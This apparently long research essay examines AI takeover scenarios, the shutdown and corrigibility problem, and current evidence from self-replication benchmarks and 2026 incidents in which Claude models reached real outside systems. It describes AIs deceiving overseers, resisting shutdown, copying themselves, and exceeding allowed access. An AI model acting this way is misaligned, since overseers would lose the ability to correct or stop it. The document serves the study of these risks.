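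In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. It cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share and brings in outside researchers, who question isolated copies and find that they contradict one another. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a series of AIs whose reasoning people can at first read. The US government also transfers rival companies' chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The new AIs have very different goals from Agent-5's, but people give them nearly as much power, including influence with the President, robot factories and weapons. Most people do well, though a small committee controls the AIs.

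Kokotajlo and colleagues have revised their forecasts several times. They regarded 2027 as the most likely year for AI to match people at most mental work, but their medians were later. In July 2025 they made their median for a superhuman programmer a year and a half later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, gave earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

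The dates became slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which estimates that AI has been progressing at 70–90% of the story's pace. At 75%, AI would reach the programming milestone in mid-2027. The update also reports some misses. For example, China begins merging its AI companies into a national project in mid-2026 in the story, but this does not seem to have happened. The match so far is much stronger evidence for the early chapters, which are about programming, than for the later ones, in which an AI deceives a government.

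Paul Christiano doubted that a catastrophe would involve one AI taking its creators by surprise, and his *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes two other possibilities. In the first, AI makes society much better at pursuing things it can measure, such as profits or reported crime, than at pursuing what people care about. Human judgement slowly loses its influence, much as in gradual disempowerment. In the second, training happens to produce AI systems that seek influence. They behave well in tests because this helps them gain influence, so companies and governments deploy them widely. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster causes many of them to fail or turn on people at about the same time, and society depends on them too much to recover. None of these systems needs an overall plan or a large lead over the others.

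| | Bostrom | Sable | *AI 2027*, race ending | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A seed AI in a laboratory | One company's new model | An AI that does a company's research | Many AI systems in ordinary use |
| Speed | No dates, but probably fast | It goes astray overnight, and the rest takes far longer | Under three years | Gradual, possibly with a sudden collapse |
| Number of AIs | One | One, in many copies | Two rivals that merge | Many |
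| Main source of resources | Its own superhuman abilities | Theft, paid work and human helpers | Companies, officials and investors | Customers and employers |
| Last chance to intervene | Before it finishes preparing in secret | While it runs only on the company's computers | About December 2027 | No clear moment |

### Does intelligence bring power?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether a large gain in intelligence would bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compared a superintelligence's relation to people with a person's relation to a mouse. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's to a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain, but it doesn't rule over mice. A member of the reading group added that people 20,000 years ago could do far less than people today, even though human intelligence has changed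 little since. Most of the difference comes from accumulated knowledge and technology.

This is a good argument against assuming that intelligence alone brings power. But an AI that has learned from most of what people have written starts with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge. It lacks the factories, institutions and legal rights that turn knowledge into power, and would have to get them from people or do without them. It would have several advantages in doing so.

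An AI can be copied. Training a model is expensive, but the chips that trained it can then run many copies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs only 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-4's predecessor. However, output doesn't grow in proportion to the workforce. In an earlier chapter, OpenBrain's copies are equivalent to 50,000 of the world's best programmers working 30 times faster, but the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast.

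Speed helps an AI most when people are slow to respond. If a committee takes two weeks to investigate an AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person, the AI has almost two years of thinking time to prepare its answers. This speed would be a great advantage in programming or negotiation, but much less useful in tasks that depend on waiting, such as seeing whether a chemical reaction works.

The simplest source of money is paid work. An AI that stays inside its company doesn't need its own bank account, because the company spends the revenue on more chips. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the growth of Anthropic's annualised revenue at about tenfold a year for several years.

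An AI that had escaped would have to rent computers to run on. Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour to run and sells its work for $10 an hour. Each hour of work would pay for five more, and the number of copies could grow very quickly. But if many companies offer similar AI, competition might push the price down to $2.20. Ten hours of work would then pay for only eleven more. A rogue AI would therefore make large profits only if it stole or did something its competitors could not.

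An AI that became conspicuously rich might also provoke a reaction. When members of the reading group discussed an AI that earned trillions by trading shares, one member replied that governments would shut the stock markets before they let a single trader become so dominant. That may be too confident, but there is a real limit to what an AI could do with money, because money loses its value if people refuse to provide goods and labour in exchange for it.

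Persuasion could help an AI avoid such a refusal. Agent-5 knows what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure it never appears. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that their plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is plausible because the officials already want to believe the AI is safe.

An AI without a body also needs people to act for it. Most of them would not have to know its goals. A contractor who installs servers rarely asks what programs will run on them, and in *AI 2027* workers who have lost their jobs to AI take well-paid work building its factories. Others might help knowingly, for money or because they sympathised with it. *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, predicts that a superintelligence would avoid alarming anyone until it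 was confident that a first strike would succeed. Any helper who knew the AI's goals might reveal them, so the need for secrecy would limit how many such people it could recruit.

### Hastings, Mexico and Bengal

People who expect a takeover often cite conquests in which a small force defeated a much larger society. In 1066 a few thousand Normans and their allies beat the English at Hastings, and within a generation they held most of the land. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with several hundred men, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than two hundred. The invaders had moderate advantages in weapons, organisation and experience, but they were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. A superintelligence would presumably have much larger advantages.

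These cases show that numbers and wealth do not guarantee safety, but luck and division explain much of the outcome. The English army had fought off a Norwegian invasion less than three weeks before Hastings, where its king died. Cortés had many thousands of local allies who resented Aztec rule. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war, and smallpox devastated both empires. The examples are also selective, because failed expeditions are less famous. The invaders could also march and find their own food, whereas an AI begins in data centres that its opponents own and supply with electricity.

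The comparison is too reassuring in another way. The Normans needed English peasants to farm the land and pay taxes, so they had a reason to keep them alive. An AI with enough robots would have no such reason.

The British East India Company is a closer parallel to *AI 2027*. The company came to India to trade, and acquired an army and the right to collect taxes through war, treaties and alliances with local rulers who found it useful. It came to govern much of the subcontinent, starting with Bengal. But Parliament could regulate the company, and the British Crown took over its territories in 1858. Nobody would have such authority over a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

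### Factories, electricity and permission

Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that even a superintelligence would have to wait for machines and materials. They imagine it directing the conversion of existing factories about five times faster than the United States converted its own in the Second World War. American factories build about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. They also calculate that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. From this they guess that a robot economy could reproduce itself in about a year, and eventually much faster.

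The comparison with a car factory is generous, because a car factory doesn't make the steel, chips or machine tools it uses. An economy that could survive without people would have to make all of these and build the plants that produce advanced chips. In *AI 2027*, one Taiwanese company supplies more than 80% of America's AI chips.

The growth rate also determines how long people would have to react. If the robot economy began at 1% of the size of the human one and doubled every year, it would take 6.6 years to catch up, or 3.3 years if it doubled every six months. For much of that time it would need human suppliers, who could refuse to deliver.

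Electricity might cause further delays. A commenter on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, complained that *AI 2027* doesn't model the legal and political obstacles to getting electricity. Other customers have already reserved most of the planned growth in the grid, so AI companies would have to outbid them and fight over permits. Experiments also take time. Better simulations could reduce the number of tests a new robot needs, but some would still have to happen in the real world.

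In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments waive most regulations in special zones because each fears falling behind the other. Laws slow an AI only while officials want to enforce them. These bottlenecks could give people years to stop an AI they recognised as a threat, but if they thought it was making them rich and safe, they would probably spend that time helping it to remove the bottlenecks.

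An AI could also take power long before it could live without people. Human dictators depend on other people's work, and an AI that controlled payments, weapons and power grids might force people to keep working too. But if it killed everyone while it still needed them, its electricity would soon fail. Human extinction therefore requires much more industrial progress than a takeover does.

### Would the defenders have AI too?

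*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) makes the most detailed case that people could defend themselves. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He thinks this fits badly with the scenario's own claim that medicine will have cured cancer and even ageing by 2029.

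Buterin first questions whether a biological attack would work. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, rapid detection and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold, for a combined reduction of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18-fold. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would cut that to one or fewer, and outbreaks would tend to die out. The calculation assumes that almost everyone has these protections before an attack, which is unlikely within a few years at today's pace. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install air filters.

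He concedes that such a war would still be extremely dangerous, but thinks a high probability of at least partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already held a powerful position. If the AI already had most of what it wanted, even a smaller chance of failure might deter it, because it would have little to gain.

These defences would be of little use if the leading AI controlled the police, hacked the equipment or convinced people they didn't need it. Buterin thinks people can prevent all three. Security could remain under local control. Software developers could use AI to find their own bugs before releasing a program, which would eventually favour defenders over hackers. People could also have AI on their own devices that serves their interests and warns them about manipulation.

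In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that real events would probably be messier, perhaps more like a war than a single strike. Kokotajlo's main objection is that the people in the race ending have no loyal AI, because nobody has learned how to align one. By the time anyone does, the company and the government trust Agent-5, which can obstruct rivals through regulation or drive them out of business. It could also fund many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Kokotajlo doubts this would arouse enough suspicion, since people can rarely tell bad intentions from an ordinary difference in priorities.

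Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the work on three kinds of intelligence explosion, was more optimistic in the same discussion. He suggested that OpenBrain's employees could ask human experts to list the best defences and compare that list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be some evidence that the AI was holding back. He also thought that defenders with an AI six months behind the leader might be able to prevent a takeover, because building the physical means for one would take years. Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too long. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to take more than three months.

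Having several equally capable AIs might not protect people. Researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that if all of them were misaligned, they could cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter thought one of the AIs might instead side with people in exchange for a larger share. A third replied that people could not enforce the deal once the AI stopped needing them.

Buterin is more convincing about biological weapons and about the assumption that only one side makes progress, but Kokotajlo's point that defenders need an AI they can trust is harder to answer. The gap between developers currently looks fairly small. According to one index in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, China's best models are about four months behind the leading American ones, although the update suggests that the true gap is larger. The gap might not stay small, because accelerating growth would widen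 it, as Buterin himself told the podcast 80,000 Hours. Companies that train their models in similar ways may also give them similar faults, so having many AI suppliers doesn't ensure that any of them is trustworthy.

### Which steps does the conclusion need?

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer Sable's story as a forecast. They argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the route, just as you can expect a strong chess program to beat you without knowing what moves it will make. This is a fair answer to someone who rules out one weapon and concludes there is no danger. But chess players start with equal pieces, and even a much stronger player can lose after giving up enough of them. A convincing argument that an AI would take over has to explain how an AI that starts with very little gets enough resources to win.

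In every scenario, AI systems gain control of things that people depend on, and people fail to take that control back while they still can, because they don't see the danger or think that acting would mean giving up too much. For the takeover to succeed, anyone who does resist must also lack AI that is strong and trustworthy enough to help. A takeover doesn't require an overnight escape, a pandemic, superhuman persuasion or any particular date, and Christiano's version doesn't require a single AI in charge.

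The first of these conditions is the easiest to believe, since companies and governments already have strong commercial and military reasons to give AI more access. The last is the least certain, because it depends on how closely rival developers keep pace with one another and on whether any of them can align a very capable AI. The scenarios assume answers to both questions.

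## Why might people be unable to stop or correct it?

Stuart Russell disputes the common reply to warnings about superintelligence, that people could switch it off. He argues that a machine can't achieve its goal once it is off, so a capable one has a reason to keep running, whatever its goal is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, suggests that switching off an advanced AI may be no easier than winning at Go against AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best players.

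An AI with a reason to resist being shut down might not resist, or might try and fail. Much of the theory is about whether designers could remove that reason, while the practical arguments are about whether people would still be able and willing to use an off switch.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. It must let them change it or turn it off, and preferably help them do so. It must not deceive or manipulate them. If a safety measure such as an off switch breaks, the AI should repair it or at least tell someone. Any new AI it builds must be corrigible too.

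A designer might try to stop an AI from resisting shutdown by penalising it for deceiving people or blocking its off switch. Soares and colleagues object that the AI would then have a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the designer's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a cooling coil added to a toaster that burns the bread. They would rather build an AI that never has a motive to resist than prevent it from acting on one.

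Removing an AI's motive to resist shutdown is difficult. Suppose an AI expects to gain 10 units of value, by its own standards, if it keeps working. Its designers also give it a fixed reward for shutting down after someone presses a button. If the reward is 5, the AI does better by keeping people away from the button. If the reward is 15, it does better by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 10 makes it indifferent, but only while it still expects to gain exactly 10 from working.

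The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a method called utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the AI's reward to equal what it would expect to gain if nobody pressed the button. In the simple model that Soares and colleagues studied, such an AI shuts down on request and won't give up anything merely to make a press more or less likely. But it also won't give up anything to keep the button working. For example, when writing software for a fleet of construction machines, it would leave out the shutdown command if making the machines obey it took slightly more effort.

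The AI might also arrange to have its own button pressed. Suppose it gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, an average of 5 from watching the toss. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the AI's expected gain without a press would be 10, and the method would credit it with 10 for a press as well. The AI would therefore expect to gain 10 by building the arm, twice as much as by watching. An AI that couldn't reach its button might do damage whenever things went badly, to make people press the button.

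Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear for an AI in the middle of a task. Soares and colleagues imagine one halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all its machines at once may endanger people nearby, but taking the building down first would require parts of the AI to keep running for days.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) sets three requirements for a useful AI that people can shut down. The AI should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. An AI that did nothing would meet the first two, so the difficulty is combining them with competence.

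Thornley proved three theorems about this. In the simplest, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. He assumes that its preferences are consistent in several standard ways, and that it cares about results but not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. Such an agent will try to prevent or cause a press, depending on which outcome it prefers, and will leave the button alone only if it has no preference. Thornley also found that more patient agents will sacrifice more to control the button, which is a problem because long projects require patience. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the earlier results by proving that no single reward can make an agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' formal requirements in every environment of a broad class. It proposes ranking several rewards in strict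 order, so that the agent considers its task only when choosing among actions that satisfy the safety rewards. Designers would still have to define those safety rewards correctly.

Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference between a longer life and a shorter one. Such an agent would care how well it used its time, whether it had five hours or ten, but would never give anything up to turn five into ten. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents to behave in nearly this way while collecting coins on a grid.

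Thorstad thinks neutrality makes an agent give up too much. In one of his examples, a game ends after two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects more coins. The neutral agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins the extra moves would bring. The operators could avoid much of this loss by deciding themselves how long the agent runs. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more worrying objection. The agent plans separately for each length of time it might run, so when it plans for the longer one, it treats surviving a shutdown command as certain, even if the chance is tiny. It might therefore prepare for a future in which the command had failed.

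### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give an AI a positive reason to accept shutdown. In their game, the AI's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the AI off.

Suppose the AI thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0. The other two choices are worth:

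acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

letting an unerring human decide = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better because the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that an AI never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out to be good or harmful.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

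0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This beats acting at once only while e is below 0.4. More generally, if the AI is at least 50% sure the action is good, it defers only when the human is less likely to be wrong than the AI is.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to an unerring human | Human error rate above which the AI won't defer |
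|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An AI that is certain an action is good gains nothing by deferring to a human, and it does worse by deferring if there is any chance the human will wrongly stop it. Refusing to defer is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a superintelligence might come to see everyone as too unreliable to defer to, like the toddler. It would usually become more confident as it learned more, and people would have to be more and more reliable for it to keep deferring to them.

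Designers could make the AI more willing to accept correction by making it less sure of its own judgement, but an AI that is too unsure is not much use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this trade-off between accepting correction and being efficient.

The philosopher Sven Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a little human error can overturn the result. In his example, an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice never errs. If the chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants is more than about 1.2%, the assistant books without asking. This limit is much lower than the 10% in the table, even though the assistant is again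 90% sure that the action is good, because a wrong refusal would be far worse for Alice than a wrong booking.

People lie about what they want, sometimes even to themselves, so an error rate above 1% is easy to believe. Neth also points out that the game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. Once people can send misleading signals, the AI's behaviour depends on its starting beliefs about what they want, which may be just as hard to specify. Some AIs might not even value the information. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, for instance, may prefer not to ask because the answer could mislead it.

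Other criticisms concern what the AI and the human each know. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the AI has information that the human lacks, and its best choice is sometimes to avoid shutdown, even though the human is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that an AI with another way to learn what people want might disable its off switch, use that other way to find out, and then decide for itself.

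The most basic objection is that uncertainty helps only if the AI is uncertain about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI whose designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to discover what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubts about the designers' flawed instructions for settling its uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes the related point that the game assumes an AI already trying to serve human interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

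### Would an AI ignore a warning?

Thorstad argues that much of this literature overlooks what an AI could learn from a request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an AI that cares at all about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

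The game's arithmetic supports him in some cases. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that a plan is worth +10 but sees a 1% chance of a disaster worth −500. It expects a gain of 4.9, so it goes ahead. Then a person who is wrong 5% of the time tells it to stop. The AI raises its estimate of the chance of disaster from 1% to about 16%, which lowers the plan's expected value to about −72. It therefore stops, even though it still thinks the person is probably mistaken.

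The calculation works only because the AI regards the disaster as bad. An AI that placed no value on human survival would take the same warning as a sign that people were about to interfere. Thorstad accepts that an AI might be this indifferent, but says those who think shutdown would be difficult need to argue for it rather than assume it. He is right that Thornley's theorems don't establish that shutdown would be difficult. But nobody has established that it wouldn't be, and a single indifferent superintelligence could be enough to cause a disaster.

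Thorstad also rejects a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár, which suggests that trained agents would often avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that every goal that fits an agent's training is equally likely. On that assumption, he says, an AI that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes could easily steal an albino snake, because it had never met one in training. Turner now sees much the same weakness in arguments that count possible goals.

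### Does mathematics rule out control?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They rely on the halting problem. Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever.

1. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
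2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T, in isolation from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. If T finishes, the new program harms people. If T runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful step.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
5. No method can do this for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

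Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as input. They conclude that no procedure could decide in every case whether the superintelligence would do harm.

The proof is sound, but it rules out a checker that works on all possible programs, and engineers need to check only the one they have built. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, behaviour that anyone can predict. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Designers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

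Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply, saying that software verification methods work only on very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering and does not follow from the theorem. Alfonseca told Synced (2021) that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all".

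The theorem also applies only to a checker that must give a correct yes or no every time. A more cautious checker could approve only the programs it could prove safe, and operators could refuse to run the rest. This checker would reject many harmless programs, but the theorem does not rule out its being right about every program it approves.

Building on this idea, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose in *Provably safe systems* that an AI whose workings nobody understands should have to supply a proof that each action it recommends meets safety requirements written by people. Checking such a proof is far easier than finding it, so people would not need to trust the AI that found it. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make finding proofs routine, and its mathematical results in 2026 make that much more believable. The harder problem is deciding what to prove. "Do not harm anyone" has no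 agreed mathematical definition, and a proof that a new vaccine is safe can be no better than the model of the human body it uses. Proofs are more promising for narrow requirements, such as limits on which computers a program can reach.

### Speed, dependence and copies

People might have a working off switch but too little time to use it against an AI that thinks many times faster than they do. In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute compares people in charge of a superintelligence to a chief executive who thinks and acts far more slowly than the rest of the company. An off switch lets people shut the system down in an emergency, but Aguirre thinks meaningful control also requires them to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour and override its decisions.

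He also argues that control is adversarial, so people would be competing with something faster and better at strategy than they are. Researchers who work on corrigibility hope to avoid this situation. But speed would be a problem even with a cooperative AI, because people can't correct a decision they learn about only after it has taken effect.

People might depend on an AI too much to be willing to turn it off. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes a chief executive whose competitors all use AI advisers. The executive gets one too, and its advice is consistently good. Eventually the executive barely understands how the AI gets its results and does little more than click "yes, go ahead". Aguirre expects people to find such systems as hard to turn off as oil companies or the internet.

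The comparison shows that shutdown could be very disruptive, but not that it would be impossible. Governments have cut off the internet across whole countries, though usually not for long. People would probably accept similar disruption if they were sure they faced a catastrophe. They would be much less likely to accept it because of an ambiguous warning, and if the AI ran hospitals and power grids, shutting it down over a false alarm could do enormous harm.

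Copies are a more direct obstacle, since an off switch stops only the computers it controls. Suppose an AI has copied itself to 100 places, and people have a 99% chance of finding each copy. If those chances are independent, they have only a 37% chance of finding them all. People also have an advantage, because a very large model needs many expensive chips to run, and big data centres are hard to hide. But a copy stored on a disk needs no chips until someone starts it, so someone could restart the AI even after people had stopped every running copy.

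### Competition between companies and states

Even people who recognised the danger might keep going because they feared what a rival would do. Aguirre sees four ways a race to superintelligence could end. The competitors could stop, by agreement or because someone forced them to. One could win and stop the others. They could destroy one another's ability to continue, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. He expects that whenever someone proposes stopping, others will reply that their rivals would rush ahead. A state might even attack a rival that it thought was about to win.

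Competitive pressure would continue after companies or states had built superintelligence. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that anyone whose competitors use superintelligence may have to use it too or lose.

Whether competitors can stop racing depends partly on whether they believe a superintelligence can be controlled. Suppose a state assigns a value of 1 to winning the race and controlling the result, 0.5 to an agreement in which both sides stop, 0 to a rival winning and keeping control, and −1 to a loss of control. Suppose also that if both sides race to build superintelligence, each is equally likely to finish first.

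| Chance that the winner keeps control | Both stop | Only this state builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

If the state thinks the winner has a 90% chance of keeping control, it does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. At 60%, it does better by stopping if the rival stops and building if the rival builds. With these values, the state's best choice changes at 75%. Two states that both put the chance at 60% could keep an agreement to stop, as long as each could check that the other was obeying it. The numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out that hurrying would probably make control harder to keep, which would make a race look worse.

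Aguirre argues that superintelligence would absorb power from its makers rather than give them more. If leaders believed this, they would have much less to gain by winning the race to build it. But belief alone may not be enough to make them stop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 435* (2025) that Aguirre's paper "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety", and Anthropic has continued to build more capable AI.

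### Could people keep control by building AI differently?

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He opposes building them until someone can guarantee that they are secure, and proposes building narrower tools instead. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, but it does little else and has no plans that a shutdown would interrupt. In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that people could get the benefits of AI from many other systems that remain human tools.

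Restricting AI to tools is the most straightforward of the proposals because it doesn't require anyone to solve the shutdown problem. It would rule out using AI for some work that needs broad knowledge and long independent effort, but many of the medical and scientific advances that people want from AI might not need these. Enforcement is the greater difficulty, because a developer can turn a general model into an agent by connecting it to other programs and letting it run, and whoever does so first may gain an advantage. The restriction would therefore need the same kind of agreement and checks as stopping the race.

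Developers could also advance in small steps, which would give people a chance to find faults while the AI was still weak enough to correct. *AGI safety from first principles* describes the hope that people can align the first AI systems of roughly human ability, and that those systems' safety research will help to build their successors. But the essay warns that fast development would leave less time to react, and cites AlphaGo and similar game-playing systems as some evidence that AI could move quickly from human level to superintelligence. An AI planning Bostrom's "treacherous turn" could appear safe at every step until it was strong enough to resist correction, and by then it might have helped design its successors.

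The remaining possibility is to make an AI want correction, or at least want to stop. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) suggests giving an AI the final goal of being shut down. Its operators would control the switch and let it reach that goal only after it had done useful work. If it escaped their control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn them that it had become capable of escaping. Soares and colleagues had already identified the main risk, that such an AI might threaten or harm people to get itself shut down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks, because an AI that could easily reach its own switch would have no need to threaten anyone, though one that couldn't might still do so.

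Paul Christiano is more hopeful about training an AI to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's power to override an AI is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal, but regards a corrigible AI as the strongest reply to that argument. According to the paper, Christiano thinks that training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility a "stable attractor", a state to which the AI tends to return after small disturbances. A mostly corrigible AI would want people to find its remaining faults, so it would help to correct them.

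If Christiano is right, developers could succeed with an imperfect definition of corrigibility, as long as it was close enough that the AI would help them fix the remaining flaws. Soares and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because they concern particular ways of combining fixed goals, and an AI might learn to defer to people without having goals of that form. But nobody knows how close the definition would have to be. Training can also reward an AI for appearing to defer while it is too weak to do anything else, and an AI that had learned only to appear deferential would have no reason to help anyone find the fault.

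## Do today's AI systems behave in ways that support the worry?

AI systems now sometimes break rules, and even break into other companies' computers, to finish a task. How far this supports the worry depends on whether it shows an ability to do harm, a tendency to do it, or a goal that explains the behavior. These are separate findings, because a system that is able to do harm may not tend to do it, and a harmful act may be a mistake rather than the result of a harmful goal. Researchers have plenty of evidence of dangerous abilities, a good deal of evidence that models tend to break rules, and very little evidence of lasting goals.

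### Can AI systems copy themselves?

An AI that could obtain computing power and copy itself there would be much harder to switch off. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published RepliBench, a set of simplified tests of the skills this would take. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access to the computers.

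AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an AI would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. For example, an AI with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested hacking and self-replication together by telling models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an AI on it (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*).

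| Model | Released | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude models improved from 6% to 81% in nine months. GPT-5.4's overall score understates its capability because the model refused the task more than half the time. Qwen3.6-27B is a fairly small Chinese model that anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing. In a separate demonstration, given a single instruction, it spread to three more computers, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

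Each server was an easy target, with one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the models which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips. The Claude and GPT models also copied a Qwen model rather than themselves, because they had no access to their own weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. To escape, a leading model would first have to steal its weights from its developer. The results show that AI models can spread copies of a model across poorly defended computers, but not that a leading model could escape and survive. The models in the table are several generations old, so today's are probably more capable.

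None of these scores shows that a model would try to copy itself without being asked. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

New evidence of what models do without being asked emerged in the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during security tests. Anthropic examined four such incidents. In each, Claude had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is usual in such tests.

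| Claude model | How it regarded the outside systems | How the session ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Time ran out while it was preparing another attack |
| Internal research model | Part of a simulated internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | The target stopped responding |
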